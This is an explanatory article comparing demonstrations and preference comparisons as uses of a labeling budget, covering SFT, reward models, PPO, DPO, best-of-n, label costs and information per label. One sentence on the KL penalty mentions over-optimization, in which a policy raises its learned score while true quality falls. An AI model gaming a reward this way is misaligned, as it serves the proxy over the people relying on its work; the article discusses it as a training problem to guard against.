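# Demonstrations or preference comparisons: how to spend a fixed annotation budget

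## What does a labeling budget buy, and how does each kind of label train a model?

Developers of language models pay people to produce two main kinds of training data. A labeler can write a demonstration, which is a full answer to a prompt for the model to imitate, or make a comparison by judging which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The two kinds of label are used with different training objectives and rarely cost the same, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much of each to buy.

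Labelers come in fairly late, after a language model has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. Pretraining supplies most of the model's knowledge but not the habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and its human input has traditionally consisted of demonstrations and comparisons. Newer pipelines add automatic checks of mathematics and code,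 which don't require a person to judge each answer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, includes the sample prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." A labeler given this as a writing task has to think of five ideas and put them into words, which gives the developer a new text. In a comparison task, the labeler reads two lists that the model has already generated and records which is better. Suppose list A suggests a mentor, a course and a change of project, while list B recommends a vacation three times in different words. The labeler marks A as better. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

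### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model so that the demonstrated answers become more probable. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the demonstrated answer, made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training minimizes the loss

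$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $D_{\text{SFT}}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $y_{<t}$ is the answer's tokens before position $t$, and the logarithm is natural. Since the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the sum is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data. SFT also normally leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict what users will ask.

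To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, we shorten the demonstrated answer to the career prompt to three tokens, "Find a mentor", and ignore the marker that ends an answer.

| Token | Probability before update | Loss before | Probability after update | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| mentor | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
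| Whole answer | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.048 | 3.04 |

The update has made the demonstrated answer almost five times as probable, and the loss has dropped from 4.61 to 3.04. The loss depends only on the probability of the demonstrated wording, so putting probability on "Seek" as the first word does not lower it, even though "Seek a mentor" is equally good advice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) similarly criticize the loss for not distinguishing serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as picking a different synonym.

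### Turning comparisons into a score

A comparison contains no text for the model to copy, so developers need some way to turn choices into a training signal. Most start from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests that also underlies chess ratings. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that labelers' choices are noisy readings of those scores. The probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is

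$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A to prompt $x$, the sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95.

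The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes none of them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their labelers' demonstrations had an average score of zero. If labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. Lambert lists such intransitive preferences among the ways real judgments depart from the theory.

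The scores themselves come from a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, and it often starts as a copy of the SFT model. Write $y_w$ for the answer the labeler chose (the winner), $y_l$ for the one the labeler rejected, $D_C$ for the set of comparisons and $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the labelers' actual choices:

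$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_C}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

In an invented example using the same two career lists, the reward model initially scores list A, the labeler's choice, at 0.2 and list B at 0.7. The gap is −0.5, so the predicted probability that a labeler picks A is 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. After an update, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, which raises the predicted probability to 0.55 and lowers the loss to 0.60. A reward model that scored both lists equally would have a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so on this pair the model was worse than a coin flip before the update and is slightly better after it.

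Labelers often see more than two answers at a time, because this spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more judgments. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, had labelers pick the best of four. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. These pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, so they switched to processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

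### Optimizing the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer can train the policy to produce answers that score well. This is the reinforcement-learning step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy receives a prompt and generates an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is

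$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$D$ now contains only prompts, and $y\sim \pi_\theta$ means that the policy generates the answers. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, usually the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers the policy generates. $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Suppose an answer scores 2.0, the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to generate it, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty on that answer is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, so the net reward is 1.7.

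Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where that model's scores are most likely to be reliable. Staying close to those answers guards against over-optimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls.

The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper. The best policy is

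$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

which takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the score, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 1. If only two answers were possible, equally likely under the reference model and with scores of 1 and 0, then $\beta = 1$ would give the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.73, and $\beta = 0.1$ would give it more than 0.9999. A real model can write an astronomical number of answers, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all of them. That is why developers approach the solution step by step with reinforcement learning and do not compute it.

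### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the score in terms of that policy. Write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the policy in training has become more likely than the reference model to write answer $y$, and $s^*(x,y)$ for the same quantity under the best policy. The score is then

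$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical for both answers, so it cancels. Putting $s_\theta$, which belongs to the policy in training, where $s^*$ stood gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_C}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

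This is the reward-model loss with $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the score. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of list A and halves that of list B, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

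DPO can train on a fixed file of comparisons, without the policy generating any text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that it is simpler to implement and trains more stably than the reinforcement-learning approach. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so the chosen answer does not have to become more probable. According to Lambert, the probabilities of both answers typically fall, but the rejected answer's falls more.

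### Best-of-n

The simplest use of a reward model involves no further training of the policy. In best-of-n, the model writes $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to the user's prompt and a program returns the one with the highest score:

$$y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r_\phi(x, y_i).$$

The policy's parameters don't change. The improvement still comes from comparisons, since they trained the reward model, but the developer must also generate $n$ answers every time someone uses the system. Rejection sampling, a related method, does this extra generation during training instead. The developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones and runs SFT on them. The model then trains on its own writing, and the human contribution is still the comparisons used to train the reward model.

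These methods differ in the policy's target. SFT has a fixed target, an answer someone has written, and the loss measures how improbable that answer is under the policy. Preference optimization has no such text. Reinforcement learning searches the policy's own answers for ones that score well, including answers no labeler has read. Best-of-n does the same kind of search over $n$ candidates at inference time. DPO does not sample new answers during training, but its target is still the policy that would do best on a score inferred from the comparisons.

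### The budget

Let $n_D$ be the number of demonstrations a developer buys and $c_D$ the price of each, and let $n_C$ and $c_C$ be the same quantities for comparisons. The budget is

$$B = c_D \times n_D + c_C \times n_C.$$

The developer has to choose the $n_D$ and $n_C$ that give the best model without spending more than $B$. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) study this problem in *Balancing the Budget* and point out that a budget can be counted in examples or in money. The choice of unit can greatly change a result. Suppose, with invented prices, that a demonstration costs 10 dollars and a comparison 2 dollars, and that a developer splits 10,000 dollars evenly between them. That buys 500 demonstrations and 2,500 comparisons. The SFT share, the fraction of the budget that goes to demonstrations, is then 50 percent in money but 17 percent in examples. Rankings make the count of examples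 ambiguous too, because a labeler who ranks nine answers completes one task but produces 36 pairs.

The equation leaves out several costs, starting with the cost of obtaining prompts. Raghavendra and colleagues assume that the developer already has them, which was not true for the first InstructGPT models. Customers seldom sent instruction-like prompts to the original GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues paid labelers to write some. Their final training sets held about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts needed no human labels, but that stage of training required them.

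An annotation budget also leaves out the cost of compute, though this hardly matters for small models. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on hardware that rents for about $1.75 an hour. That is less than 0.02 cents per example, compared with an outside estimate of 50 cents to a dollar for a human annotation. (The paper gives an even lower compute figure, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) But they used an efficient fine-tuning method, kept to models under 10 billion parameters, and chose offline methods such as DPO. Full reinforcement learning keeps several models running at once and generates new answers throughout training, so leaving out compute hides a larger cost when comparisons are used this way.

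A price per label also leaves out engineers' time. Raghavendra and colleagues assume this time is equal for both kinds of data, a reasonable simplification when someone only has to run SFT or DPO on a finished file. Collecting new comparisons from people takes more work, and engineers have to supervise it. Lambert says comparisons work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model being trained, so the team has to keep that model available to labelers while they work. A typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the team should expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones.

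## How much cheaper is a comparison than a demonstration?

In studies that timed both tasks, a comparison took about a quarter to two-thirds as long as a demonstration. For either task, the labeler has to read the prompt and any material that comes with it. In a comparison, the labeler then reads and judges two answers instead of writing one, so the time saved varies a good deal from task to task.

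### Measured times

The most detailed timings come from an OpenAI paper, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), which divided books into passages of about 600 tokens. Labelers either wrote a summary of a passage or judged which of two model-written summaries was better. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took another 4, and judging a pair took 1.5. Including reading time, a demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4.

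Labelers usually made three comparisons for each passage they read, which cut the reading time to about 0.8 minutes per comparison and the total to 2.3 minutes. The observed average was lower, at 1.8 minutes, perhaps because the three pairs came from only three summaries, so labelers had less new text to read.

Write $t_r$ for the reading time, $t_w$ for the writing time, $t_j$ for the time to judge one pair and $k$ for the number of comparisons per reading. The ratio of a demonstration's time to a comparison's is

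$$R = \frac{t_r + t_w}{t_r/k + t_j}.$$

With the book-passage times, $R$ is 1.6 when $k$ is 1 and 2.8 when $k$ is 3. $R$ cannot exceed 4.3, however many comparisons share a reading, because each pair still takes 1.5 minutes to judge.

Having a labeler read a passage once and produce several labels from it works less well for demonstrations than for comparisons. Wu and colleagues briefly asked labelers to write several summaries of one passage at different lengths, but stopped because the summaries were too similar. Comparisons on the same passage also overlap, so a model learns less from three of them than from three on separate passages.

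The formula also shows that a comparison saves little time when reading takes up most of the work. A labeler needed more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book, and more than an hour to write the summary. Someone who read a book to make one comparison would save at most the hour or so of writing, or roughly 8 percent of the total. The researchers avoided this problem by giving labelers short passages, and later collections of model-written summaries, instead of entire books.

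Checking facts can also remove much of the time advantage of comparisons. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web and quoting the pages it found. Labelers took about 15 minutes to write a demonstration, which involved searching for sources, collecting quotations and composing an answer, and about 10 minutes to make a comparison. In the full comparison procedure, they read both answers with their references, rated how trustworthy the sources were and marked how well the evidence supported each claim before choosing. For most of the project, nine comparison tasks in ten required only the final rating, and labelers never had to do independent research. Stricter checking would probably have made the comparisons slower.

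The time difference can be larger for professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from the work of 44 occupations, reports times for 220 tasks whose products include spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. An expert took 404 minutes on average to produce the work, while a grader took 109 minutes to assess it. These times come from an evaluation project rather than training-data collection. Experts estimated their own working times, which other experts checked, while software recorded the graders' times. Graders also wrote justifications and sometimes ranked more than two pieces of work, so a bare comparison might take less time.

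The table shows how many labels a developer would get at each of these rates by spending all 100 hours of labeling on one kind.

| Task | Minutes per demonstration | Minutes per comparison | Ratio | 100 hours buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passage, one comparison per reading | 6.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 920 demonstrations or 1,500 comparisons |
| Book passage, three comparisons per reading | 6.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 920 demonstrations or 2,600 comparisons |
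| Answer with web references | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 400 demonstrations or 600 comparisons |
| Professional work product | 404 | 109 | 3.7 | 15 demonstrations or 55 comparisons |

Choosing comparisons gets the developer 1,680 extra labels in the second row but only 200 in the third. The advantage is largest when an answer is slow to write but quick to check, and it shrinks when the judge has to repeat much of the writer's reading or research. These times can't show whether the extra labels make a better model.

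Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. At their average speeds, that is roughly 1,550 hours of writing and 3,600 hours of judging, so demonstrations made up 22 percent of the labels but 30 percent of the labeling time. The researchers set aside about 5,500 comparisons, which took over 900 hours, for evaluation instead of using them to train the final reward model.

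More recent papers have timed judgments but not demonstrations, so they give no ratio. They do show how much judging time varies. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took just under a minute per item to judge responses in a conversation, and about 6 minutes in total when they also explained their reasoning aloud afterward. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a plain comparison of two long answers to a deliberately difficult question took annotators 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes.

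In that study, marking the phrases that annotators liked or disliked added only 36 seconds, since they had already done the reading. A language model then rewrote the disliked phrases, and each rewrite produced another training pair. A session produced 10.4 pairs on average, at about 44 seconds of human time per pair. This reduces annotation time per pair much as a shared reading does, although most of the pairs depend on the model's revisions.

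### Prices in dollars

The price of a label is the time it takes multiplied by the hourly wage, so if the same people write demonstrations and judge comparisons, the price ratio equals the time ratio. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, a WebGPT demonstration would cost $5.00 and a comparison $3.33. If the developer instead paid specialists $100 an hour to write and generalists $20 to judge, the demonstration would cost $25 and the price ratio would rise from 1.5 to 7.5.

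Raghavendra and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate data for grade-school mathematics in early 2025, at $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of about 2:1. For human labels, they cite earlier papers' figures of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, which they describe as a ratio between 2:1 and 1:1.

Dividing the prices doesn't give that range. A demonstration at $0.50 costs 0.75 times as much as a comparison at $0.67, and one at $1.00 costs 1.5 times as much. On these figures, a demonstration could be cheaper than a comparison.

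Both human figures are imperfect proxies. The demonstration price comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which reports per-example costs obtained from the creators of three natural language inference datasets. The task in these datasets is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each example cost about $0.50, $0.64 or $1.00, depending on the dataset, including validation by other people. A worker creating an example typically writes one sentence to go with a given text, which takes far less work than writing a full answer to a user's question.

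The comparison price of $0.67 was calculated from a price list. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) applied Google Cloud's charge for text classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, to a Reddit post and two candidate summaries, which averaged 304 words in total. Raghavendra and colleagues write that the comparisons cost Lee's team this much, but no one had paid that price for them. Lee and colleagues also note that they left out the cost of training annotators and the difference between expert and crowd pay. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) uses the same calculation, so its matching figure is not independent evidence.

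At $15 an hour, $0.67 pays for less than three minutes of work. That would cover a comparison of book summaries when labelers share the reading, but not one of the WebGPT comparisons. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, provide a fairer match for the inference datasets, because their figures for writing and labeling are for the same task. They estimate that labeling an existing example takes at least 45 seconds and creating a new one takes at least one minute, a ratio of only 1.3. The labels are classifications, though, so these figures don't directly measure how long it takes to compare two answers.

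These problems weaken the estimate of human prices more than they weaken the study's budget experiments. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated price ratios from 10:1 in favor of comparisons to 1:5 in favor of demonstrations. Both the stated and the corrected figures fall well within that range.

Actual spending on comparisons also varies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, estimates that each human-labeled pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Some of the paper's authors labeled data without pay, so the cash cost understates the work.

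Expert labor costs more. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI models, advertises average pay of $86 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering up to that rate, and the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a still higher figure. Specialists are also paid to judge outputs. According to Fortune, Mercor's contractors grade models' work against detailed rubrics, or lists of criteria. A buyer therefore can't assume that cheaper workers will do the judging.

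The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* gives a rare unit price for written answers. OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions in fields such as biology and law. Each answer took about two hours on average, so it cost roughly $200.

The closest figure for expert judgments comes from *JudgmentBench* (2026), for which 51 lawyers assessed machine-written legal work. They made 1,530 pairwise judgments and 1,539 rubric scores in about 242 hours. The researchers valued this time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they had recruited the lawyer, for a total of $48,500. That comes to about 5 minutes and $16 per assessment. The tasks and wages differ too much to compare this meaningfully with the $200 figure for expert demonstrations. GDPval is a better guide because it covers both demonstration and grading on the same tasks. At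 median wages, its experts' work was worth $361 per task and the grading $86, a ratio of 4.2. Patwardhan and colleagues say these wages are probably too low for such experienced people.

### Quality control and repeated judgments

A developer also has to pay for checking the labels' quality. An editor can often recognize a careless demonstration by reading it, but a careless comparison is a single choice that looks the same as a considered one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that preference labels usually have no true answer to check against, since careful people can disagree. The finished model's performance doesn't help much either, because it is known late and reflects the work of many annotators.

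Nakano and colleagues dealt with this by paying applicants for a trial of several hours and checking their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeler. Each comparison took 10 minutes, so the set took a labeler nearly 17 hours. Labelers agreed with the researchers 74 percent of the time and with one another 73 percent.

Those rates help explain why the test set had to be so large. Suppose a careful labeler agrees with the researchers 74 percent of the time and one who picks at random agrees 50 percent of the time. By a standard statistical calculation, telling them apart with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction takes about 40 shared comparisons. Detecting a labeler who is careless only some of the time takes more.

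Demonstrations need checking too. In the book project, a second labeler often gave detailed feedback on completed tasks, and the original labeler could reply. GDPval tasks went through an average of five human reviews each. Neither paper reports checking costs separately for each kind of label, so they don't show which is more expensive to check.

Many projects buy several judgments of each pair so that a majority can outvote one person's mistake, but this quickly uses up the price advantage of comparisons. With the book-passage times, three people judging the same pair would take 7 minutes in total, slightly more than one demonstration. With the WebGPT times, they would take 30 minutes, twice as long as a demonstration. A developer can keep the price advantage by buying one judgment on each of three different pairs instead, but the labels will be noisier.

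*PlaylistEval* (2026) tests models that judge answers about long videos. Three annotators judged each pair, with median times of 7 to 11 minutes, even though software had already picked out the relevant moments. At the average pay of $8.23 an hour, three judgments cost about $2.90 to $4.50 per pair. A further 10 percent of the items were easy attention checks, and the researchers discarded all the ratings of anyone who failed one. For text, *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a price for human annotation of 6.3 yuan per pair with three annotators, or 2.1 yuan per judgment.

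### Fresh comparisons and reusable demonstrations

Comparisons can also become less useful during training, because they work best on answers from a recent version of the policy. Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in weekly batches, and gathered new ones on the latest version before each new round of tuning. A good demonstration stays useful even when the developer switches to another model, at least until the new model can write a better answer unaided.

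Reuse can make a demonstration cheaper than a comparison. If a developer keeps every demonstration but replaces every comparison for each new model, then at the WebGPT times and $20 an hour, a demonstration costs $2.50 per model after two models, while a comparison still costs $3.33. With the book-passage times and three comparisons per reading, the demonstration becomes cheaper only with the third model, at 72 cents per model against 78 cents for a comparison.

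Few developers would have to replace all their old comparisons, however. Wu and colleagues kept training on all their past comparisons as new ones came in. Nakano and colleagues pooled comparisons of answers from models that differed in size and training method, to avoid wasting data. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both released in 2024, on summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had published in 2020. With DPO, the old comparisons still improved the newer models' summaries.

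## How much can a model learn from one label of each kind?

Wu and colleagues estimated that a comparison carries less than one bit of information and a demonstration potentially thousands. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. These figures count everything a label records, whether or not it is relevant to the quality of the model's answers. So although a demonstration took at most four times as long as a comparison in the timing studies, its higher bit count doesn't by itself show that it is the better use of the budget.

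### Wording and quality

The figure of thousands is an upper limit. Passage summaries in the book project could be up to 128 tokens long, and GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If every token were equally likely, a 128-token summary would carry about 2,000 bits. However, a pretrained model already assigns high probability to most of the words, and a likely word carries little information. The number of bits in a demonstration is its SFT loss before training divided by the natural logarithm of 2. The three-token answer "Find a mentor" had a loss of 4.61, or 6.6 bits. At that rate, 128 tokens would carry about 280 bits.

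Most of the demonstration's 280 bits concern wording. Suppose that one in eight of the model's own answers is as good as the labeler's. Learning that the labeler's answer is in this best eighth provides 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. The other 277 bits identify which good answer the labeler wrote. SFT trains the model on all 280 without distinguishing the two kinds. Some of the wording, such as a required format, may be worth teaching, but much of it is accidental.

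A comparison shows which answer the labeler judged better, but not why. If list A in the career example was both longer and more varied, a reward model can't learn from that pair whether the labeler preferred it for its variety or its length. It needs other pairs, including some in which the labeler preferred the shorter list.

Wu and colleagues also quantify the overlap between comparisons that share answers. Three answers can be ranked in only six ways, so the three pairwise comparisons carry log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits instead of 3. If a labeler prefers A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C is predictable.

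### Noise

Labelers' mistakes reduce the information further. To turn the WebGPT labelers' 73 percent agreement with one another into an accuracy, suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that every labeler picks it with the same probability $p$ on every pair, and that labelers make their mistakes independently. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

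$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, one judgment carries the following number of bits about which it is:

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

An agreement rate of 73 percent implies that each labeler is right about 84 percent of the time and that a comparison carries about 0.36 bits. WebGPT labelers took ten minutes per comparison, so each produced roughly 2 bits an hour. The table includes the agreement rate of nearly 80 percent that Wu and colleagues measured among labelers who had read a whole book and judged model-written summaries of it.

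| Agreement between two labelers | Accuracy of each labeler | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 |
| 73% (WebGPT) | 84% | 0.36 |
| 80% (roughly the rate for whole books) | 89% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The assumptions are only approximately true. Nakano and colleagues let labelers rate two answers as equally good, and counted half an agreement when only one of the two ratings being compared was neutral. If labelers share a bias, for example toward long answers, they agree on mistakes and are less accurate than the formula implies.

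Pairs also differ in difficulty. Labelers would agree 73 percent of the time if they were always right on 46 percent of the pairs and guessed on the rest. A developer who could identify the clear pairs would get 0.46 bits per comparison on average, while one who couldn't would get 0.16. The 0.36 figure is therefore a maximum only if all pairs are equally hard.

The same calculation helps decide whether to judge one pair several times or several pairs once each. If annotators are 84 percent accurate, three people's judgments of one pair carry about 0.71 bits in total, while single judgments of three different pairs carry 1.09 bits.

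### Choosing the pairs

A developer can also get more from each judgment by choosing the pairs well. When two answers are almost equally good, the labeler's choice between them is nearly random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler picks the better of two answers whose scores differ by 0.2 points only 55 percent of the time, and that choice provides less than 0.01 bits of information about which answer is better. When the scores differ by three points, the choice provides about 0.7 bits. But a pair with a large gap is worth judging only if the developer can't already predict which answer the labeler will choose.

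Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated several ways of choosing pairs. They gave 100 items hidden values and had a program generate noisy judgments, including ties. Their best method adapts the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which matches players with similar results. The first round uses random pairs, and later rounds favor pairs with the largest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the estimated probability that the first item wins. This product is highest when $p$ is 50 percent.

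Many of the pairs chosen by that rule have a real difference for the labeler to find, because early estimates are close together mainly for lack of data. On average, the method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons. Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to recover the hidden values more accurately, so choosing the pairs reduced the number of comparisons by about 86 percent.

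The saving would probably be smaller in language-model training. In the simulation, 100 items formed only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons covered each pair three or four times on average, whereas a prompt usually has only a few answers to compare. The simulation also involved no language model or reward model. With the Swiss method, labelers also have to work in rounds, because the developer has to analyze each round's results before choosing the next pairs.

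### Behavior the model never produces

Labelers can rank only the answers in front of them, however well a developer chooses the pairs. Wu and colleagues took these answers from the model they were training. If that model never shows a particular useful behavior, no comparison between its answers can reward that behavior.

To train WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues collected demonstrations of people using its text-based browser, because a model pretrained on ordinary text did not know the format of the browser's commands. If two attempts contained only invalid commands, a labeler would have no useful way to choose between them.

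Rare behavior causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the model uses a good approach in one answer out of 10,000. In 1,000 comparisons, labelers see 2,000 answers, and the chance that at least one uses the approach is about 18 percent. The developer could guarantee an example by buying a single demonstration of the approach instead.

Preference optimization can still make a rare behavior common if the reward model scores it highly. In the formula for the best policy, a one-point score advantage with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 22,000. That would raise the behavior from one answer in 10,000 to more than two in three. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce the behavior if the model generates it, and the reward model has to score it correctly, perhaps without having been trained on an example of it. If the behavior's initial probability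 is zero, the formula leaves it at zero.

This limit comes from the source of the answers rather than from the comparison format. The pairs can also include answers from stronger models or from people, but if people write them, the developer is paying for demonstrations as well as comparisons.

### Can imitation exceed the demonstrators?

Comparisons may have the advantage once a model can already do the task. Nakano and colleagues collected them for WebGPT partly because they thought training on demonstrations alone was unlikely to take a model far beyond human performance. The SFT loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the demonstrators' answers in the same proportions, including the mistakes. A labeler comparing answers may recognize one that is better than any they could have written, and preference optimization can then move the policy toward it. Meta made the same argument for Llama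 2. Labelers preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of its demonstrators slightly more often than not. But comparisons carry no information once labelers can't tell which answer is better.

Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that imitation might also beat the demonstrators by producing a less noisy policy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show when this can happen in *Transcendence*. They prove that a model that perfectly imitates a group of experts, each equally likely to label any input, performs at the group's average and so can't beat its best member. Sampling at a low temperature, which makes the model favor its most probable outputs, can remove this limit.

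Suppose demonstrators give the best answer 40 percent of the time and each of six different wrong answers 10 percent of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly is also right 40 percent of the time, but a model that learns the same probabilities and always gives the most probable answer is right every time. Low-temperature sampling works much like a vote among the demonstrators in which the most common answer wins.

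Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in online games between players rated below a set limit. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play above that rating, which the researchers link to its less diverse data.

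The vote works only if the demonstrators make different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 on paragraphs of invented facts from simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had the rest replaced with random errors. With 100 experts who were each right on only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly when it always chose its most probable output. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

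Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a vote would preserve. They identify two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. If experts write mostly about what they know, the model can learn from the right expert on each topic. It can also combine facts from different experts when no single expert knows them all.

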